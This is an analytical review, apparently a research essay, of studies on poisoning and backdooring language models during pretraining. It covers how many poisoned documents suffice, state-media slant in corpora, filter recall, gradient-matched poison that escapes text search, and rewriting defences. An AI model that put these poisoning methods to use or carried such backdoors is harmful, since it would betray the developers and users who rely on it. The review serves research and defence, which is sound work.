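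*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page that accompanies the study, reports that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Partial overlap was enough for a match, so some of these documents may only quote official text. The share reached 24% among documents that mention the party's plenary meetings. If a model's beliefs about a subject depend on the balance of text about it, this figure is more relevant than the overall share.

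The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that commercial developers could have removed such text from their own corpora, so they tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3 to 10% of these phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the general web. This suggests the developers had not removed the material, though the same phrases also circulate outside state media.

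To test the effect directly, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted documents, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in roughly 80% of comparisons. But *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that ordinary text from CulturaX also moved the answers in that direction, though less strongly. Comparing the 80% figure with chance therefore overstates how much of the shift was due to state media.

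The model also trained on these documents in a concentrated block after its original pretraining, so the 6,400 figure doesn't apply to a corpus where they would be scattered among billions of others.

The evidence for commercial models comes from comparing their answers in different languages. Nine annotators compared answers to the Chinese and English versions of the same questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. State media in the training data would explain this, but so would other differences between Chinese and English text, or differences in how developers post-train for each language. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but this is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues say.

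Whether any of this counts as data poisoning depends on intent. Chinese newspapers carried scripted articles to influence Chinese readers long before anyone trained a language model on them. Princeton SPIA (2026) quotes Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, as saying that such efforts influence models "sometimes unintentionally". The study is good evidence that a large body of slanted text can reach a training set and plausibly affect a model. It is weak evidence of what a stranger could do with a few hundred pages, because a state that controls a country's newspapers can supply a far larger share of the text on a subject.

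### How much a filter has to catch

A developer who knows the source of poisoned text can exclude it. A blocklist works against the Pravda network's own domains, as hashes work against changed images, but it does not work against a comment on a respectable site. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extraction, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. They did not measure how well any of these works. Removing comments would probably be the most effective because it would keep them all out of the training data, but it would also discard a good deal of genuine conversation.

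Otherwise the developer needs a filter that recognises the poison, and a small required count makes the standard very high. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches. If M poisoned documents arrive and the attack needs T of them to remain, the filter is good enough only if:

recall > 1 − T ÷ M

| Poisoned documents that arrive | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
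|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 75% | over 90% |
| 10,000 | over 97.5% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | over 99.75% | over 99.9% |

The stricter column is there because the true threshold for the gibberish backdoor may be well below 250. If an attack needed a fixed share of a large corpus, the defender's task would be much easier. For example, an attacker who needed 155,000 documents and delivered 200,000 would fail if a filter caught a quarter of them.

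Developers have an advantage in filtering because they can discard good text without losing much of the corpus. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of a billion clean documents to catch 10,000 poisoned ones, it removes 10 million good documents, a thousand for each poisoned one, but the corpus shrinks by only 1%. A security team that had to investigate every alarm could not accept a thousand false alarms for each real one.

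Recall is harder to measure because the developer doesn't know what an attacker has planted. The developer could plant test documents and count how many the filter catches. If the filter caught all of them in a test of about 120, the developer could be 95% confident that recall is above 97.5%, but only for poison that resembles the test documents.

### Why searching for the planted text can fail

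A developer who hears of a suspected trigger, perhaps from a user who found it by chance, might search the corpus for documents that contain it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed that this search can find nothing even when the corpus is poisoned. They trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared anywhere in the training data.

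The researchers calculated the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push the parameters of a model they had trained themselves. They then searched for other sequences of tokens that together push the parameters in nearly the same direction. Training on these sequences moves a model towards giving the secret response to the secret prompt, even though the model never trains on either. The sequences share no run of words with the secret, so a text search for the secret doesn't find them.

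They tested this by pretraining models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In one test, poisoning 0.003% of the tokens was enough to make the largest model rank the secret tokens among its 20 most probable continuations every time, and further training on a billion clean tokens did not change this result. Their aim was benign, since a dataset's owner could use such a secret to prove that somebody had trained a model on the data.

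Bouaziz and colleagues also doubled the training data twice while keeping the number of poisoned tokens the same. The secret tokens were among the model's top 20 predictions in 25%, 25% and 20% of cases, so quadrupling the data hardly weakened the effect. They conclude that reaching a critical number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data. This agrees with the near-constant count found by Souly and colleagues, although the Bouaziz result rests on a single secret response in one small model.

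However, the poison was easy to spot because it reads as a jumble of words. A public quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every piece of it low quality. The researchers think a perplexity filter would catch it too, but this is doubtful because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison, which is low compared with the figures in the gibberish tests. They also give no figure for ordinary text scored the same way.

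The attacker also needs to train a similar model first and to know how the victim's model splits text into tokens, although the effect weakened rather than vanished with a different tokenizer. The secret was a few random tokens after a prompt of 256 random tokens, so it is unclear whether the method could plant a useful behaviour. Still, a developer can't assume that deleting every document containing a known trigger and retraining will remove the backdoor, so screening has to look for odd documents as well as particular strings.

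### Rewriting the data instead of filtering it

Some developers now improve the quality of web pages before training by having a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose, which also alters any text an attacker has planted. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Pages | Pages where it remained |
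|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Text repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it keeps claims but removes strange strings that have no meaning. The harmful answers remained in 70% of pages, mostly without the trigger. To make up for the rewriting, an attacker would need about one and a half times as many pages to plant a product claim, but more than eighty times as many to plant the gibberish backdoor. Rewriting therefore works best against the kind of attack used in the largest training experiments. The protection disappears if the developer also trains on the original pages.

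Graf and colleagues counted what was left in the text but did not train models on it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) did train models on rewritten text, but used fine-tuning data. For each training example, its method retrieves similar examples from a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. In tests on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five known backdoor attacks, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced it to about 40%.

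They also tested poison without a trigger, using Bowen and colleagues' recipe for harmful requests and poisoning 2% of examples. Without a defence, the four models complied with 57 to 76% of such requests. Guided rewriting lowered this to 26 to 35%, still well above the 2 to 27% before poisoning. Plain paraphrasing did little, and two of the four models complied slightly more often than with no defence.

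These results can't be applied directly to pretraining. The attacks still succeeded 30.7% of the time, and the attackers had not adapted their text to the defence. Rewriting also made one small fine-tuning experiment take 38.5% longer. Having an 8-billion-parameter model read and rewrite every token of a pretraining corpus would take about two thirds of the computation needed to train a model of that size on the same text. A developer training a much larger model might accept this, particularly if it already rewrites its data for other reasons.

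### What developers disclose about screening

The makers of Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb have published their data sources and filtering tools, which allowed Graf and colleagues to run a simulation. Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, so Waight and colleagues had to infer the contents from phrases that the models could complete. DFRLab reports that Meta applies its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring, but that description is too general to show what share of deliberately planted documents the filters catch. A private pipeline could remove nearly all poisoned comments, or let through more than the 5.5% that passed the Dolma 3 filters.

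Graf and colleagues also tested how much a published filter helps an attacker. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which versions had passed. The share that got through did not rise significantly. The filters score the whole page, so improving the comment may do little to raise its chances. For this kind of attack, at least, a developer could describe its quality filters without helping attackers much. Describing a filter designed to detect the planted text itself would be riskier, because an attacker could revise the text until it passed.

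## What larger training runs added to the academic results

The studies do not divide cleanly into academic and developer work. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models on an industry cluster, and most of the institutions behind the study by Souly and colleagues were not AI companies. Comparing what each team varied and how much computation it used is more useful than comparing where its members worked.

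### The pretraining experiments side by side

For each study's largest model, the table gives the smallest amount of poison that had some effect. Rates are shares of tokens.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model | Training tokens | Lowest effective rate | Approximate poison count | Clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion parameters | 100 billion | 0.001% | Probably several thousand short documents | SFT and DPO |
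| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 250 documents | None |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company, no trigger | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | Roughly 10,000 short questions and answers | SFT |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 2,500 documents | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |

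The word "effective" overstates the results in the last two rows. At the lowest rate, the planted preference had mostly faded after SFT, and the agent wrote the command for only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Only Zhang and colleagues used a small amount of poison to produce a strong effect that lasted through post-training, and the behaviour they planted was producing gibberish.

### How few documents had already worked

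Souly and colleagues contrast their result with the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their experiments. For a 13-billion-parameter model, that rate would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the length in the 2025 study. But Zhang and colleagues had also planted the gibberish backdoor with one million tokens, 0.001% of the total, which would be only about 600 documents of that length.

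Zhang and colleagues do not report how many documents they used, but the real number was almost certainly higher, because their documents were much shorter. According to their appendix, each one imitates a chat in which the assistant replies with a random string of 256 bytes. A tokenizer that works on bytes needs at most one token per byte, so the whole document, including its trigger and chat labels, would be about 300 tokens or fewer. A million tokens would then fill at least 3,300 documents. The description is slightly ambiguous, and if it means 256 characters, each of which can take up to four bytes, the number could be nearer 1,000.

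The million tokens are 2.4 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the 3,300 documents are 13 times as many. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether the number of documents or the amount of gibberish in them determines the poison's effect, and neither team tested the effect of document length. By either measure, one person could easily produce the amount of poison that had already worked in a 7-billion-parameter model.

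The 2024 results already implied much of the fall from 155,000 documents to 250. Poisoning 0.001% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens would take about 1,550 of the longer documents. The 2025 study reduced that number by a further factor of about six.

The larger training runs mainly added evidence about how poisoning changes as the corpus grows. Whether an attack requires a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of poisoned documents makes a modest difference at the sizes the researchers tested, but a very large one at the sizes developers use.

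### How much computation the studies used

Anthropic says earlier poisoning research was small in scale because of the computation it requires. The compute for a training run is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which allows a rough comparison between runs.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the largest poisoned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | one fiftieth |
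| Largest model of Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | about one eighth |
| Largest model of Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | about one fifth |
| Largest model of Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 1 |
| All 72 models of Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion each | 2.5 × 10²³ | 12 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 29 times |
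| Larger Olmo 3 model | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 52 times |

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outsiders estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times as many as in the largest poisoned run. The gap is presumably wider for today's leading models.

The models in the 2025 study cover a 22-fold range of sizes. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the thousandfold increase in computation needed to reach the scale of GPT-4 means about 32 times as many of each. Applying the study's result to a model of that scale therefore extends the trend by more than the entire range the study covered.

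Hu and colleagues report in their appendix that pretraining their largest model took 4.5 days on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips. At the same speed, the 13-billion-parameter run would have taken about 38 days, and all 72 models about 470 days. The 72-model study was therefore large for a university group but small for an AI company, which could train all the models in about a week with 1,024 such chips.

Even so, the total was only about four times what Zhang and colleagues had used. By the same formula, their 35 poisoned runs took 6.1 × 10²² operations. They report 1.75 × 10²³ for all their experiments, but that figure probably counts what their chips could have done at full capacity, so the formula gives a fairer comparison. They say that training used roughly 35% of that capacity, and 35% of 1.75 × 10²³ is almost exactly 6.1 × 10²².

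The nine models with 13 billion parameters account for 72% of the computation in the 2025 study. The other 63 models together took about 6.9 × 10²² operations, not much more than Zhang and colleagues had used a year earlier. With almost the same amount of computation, they could have varied the size of the corpus and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. The computation required therefore doesn't alone explain why nobody had separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus in language model pretraining at this scale.

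### Who contributed what

The core hypothesis of Souly and colleagues' paper came before the expensive runs, according to the paper's contribution statement. Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute designed and ran the experiments that led to it. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, then designed and ran the pretraining from scratch, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones at Anthropic. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute designed and ran most of the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments.

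The statement doesn't identify the early experiments that suggested the hypothesis. The paper's reference to the software used to train Pythia has an access date of June 2024, which is slight evidence that the Pythia work began before Zhang and colleagues released their results that October.

The researchers trained and evaluated the Pythia models on Baskerville, a publicly funded computer at the University of Birmingham. They also acknowledge Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol. They don't name the computers that trained the 72 models, but those computers presumably belonged to Anthropic.

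In the Pythia experiments, training for 300 steps with poison and another 1,700 on clean text took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the compute for the largest run from scratch. They needed so little because they started from partly trained models that EleutherAI had published. One purpose of the experiments was to check whether resuming an existing training run is a good substitute for starting again. The number of poisoned examples mattered most in both settings, which is encouraging for groups without the compute for full pretraining, though the two settings used different backdoors.

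Many of the same people also worked on the earlier studies. Carlini had led the work on expired domains, and he and Rando had worked with Zhang on the 2024 experiments. In 2026, all three were at Anthropic and worked on the agent study by Hu and colleagues, as did Matthew Jagielski, who had also worked on the expired-domain study.

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish attack from 2024, which makes the results easier to compare. But three of the four studies in the first table come from overlapping teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The exception is the study by Graf and colleagues, who worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

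### Later tests of the constant count

Other researchers soon built on the 2025 result. Graf and colleagues, who did not repeat the experiment, say that 250 documents are enough to put backdoors into a pretrained model. They do not mention that in the from-scratch experiments, the backdoors only made models output gibberish.

The later pretraining study by Halder and colleagues is neither a replication nor a refutation, because they did not test whether a backdoor worked.

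*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) bears more directly on the claim that the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome, although it concerns fine-tuning. It describes experiments that taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer one named person in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour persisted as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. The model's peak rate of answering in German ranged from 42% to 62% across runs.

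With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. The decline came as the dataset grew past 64,000 examples, the point at which an average batch of 128 contains fewer than one poisoned example. In another set of runs with 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German when trained with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

Clean data could also help the attack. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time, so clean data evidently did more than dilute the poison, at least in this set-up.

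These results suggest that a fixed number of poisoned documents may work across corpus sizes only when the attacker uses more than the minimum needed. In Souly and colleagues' two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so an attacker with 250 had about twice as many as the model needed to start learning it. An attacker who used close to the minimum might succeed in a smaller corpus but fail in a larger one with more clean data.

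The limit of one poisoned example per batch doesn't seem to carry over to pretraining. In the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, a poisoned document appeared only once in 48 million tokens on average, which would be less than once every twenty batches at the batch size used for Pythia. The model still learned the backdoor. A different limit could apply to pretraining, but the fine-tuning results don't show where it would be.

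### What the extra computation bought

The larger study enlarged the model and the corpus together, as developers do. This removed a confound, which is the strongest argument for the study.

Souly and colleagues also had the resources for repeated runs and trained three models for each combination of size, data and poison, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained one. The repeated runs let Souly and colleagues show that differences between model sizes were often no larger than differences between runs of the same combination.

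The two larger model sizes behaved very much alike, which makes it more believable that the required number of poisoned documents stays roughly constant as models grow. From the two smaller sizes alone, a reader might have guessed that the number keeps falling or that the results were mostly noise.

The larger runs' effect on the credibility of the results is harder to assess. A developer can more easily dismiss a result from a model with 600 million parameters than one from a 13-billion-parameter model that another developer trained. Anthropic had particular reason to trust training runs that its own staff designed. But the published studies don't show that any developer changed how it screens data as a result.

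Smaller experiments also pointed to the same pattern. Carlini and Terzis had found it in small image models in 2021, and the 2025 study includes similar evidence from its 54 models with 600 million or 2 billion parameters. These models include all the runs with half and double the usual data, and their training corpora range from 6 billion to 80 billion tokens. Training all 54 took less computation than training one model with 13 billion parameters.

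The 18 larger models took more than 93% of the total computation and extended the largest corpus from 80 billion to 260 billion tokens. This is useful, but the same computation could have answered other questions. Hu and colleagues used less than a fifth as much computation for their 36 main runs as the 72 models took, and they tested a harmful command through a full sequence of post-training. But when they reduced the amount of poison, they could do only one run for each amount. The computation for a single 13-billion-parameter model would have been enough for eight more of these runs, which would probably have shown whether the 1.4% result was noise.

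Post-training the 2025 models would have taken little extra compute. All three stages of post-training for Hu and colleagues' largest model took about 100 chip-hours, compared with about 1,730 for pretraining. The same recipe would have added only about 2% to the compute for a 13-billion-parameter run, since pretraining compute rises with both model size and corpus size. Commercial post-training is much heavier, but even a light version would have shown whether the backdoor from 250 documents persists after the model is trained to be an assistant.

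Souly and colleagues leave persistence and more complex behaviour to future work. Their result may have encouraged some of that work by making small numbers of documents seem plausible. Without it, Hu and colleagues might not have thought 2,500 documents, let alone 250, worth trying.

The change in experimental design seems to have contributed more than the size of the largest models. Holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the size of the corpus answered a question that the 2024 experiments could not, and much cheaper runs could have provided most of that answer. The 13-billion-parameter runs made the answer more convincing, but whether it applies to commercial models remains almost as uncertain as before.

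Developers, unlike universities, could test whether a small number of poisoned documents can backdoor a model trained on a full-sized corpus, and whether the backdoor survives real post-training. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers do this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, which would take almost no extra computation because the models are being trained anyway. The developers of Gaperon have already planted harmless triggers in open models. For a commercial developer, the main drawback would be the risk of leaving a planted behaviour in a product that people use.
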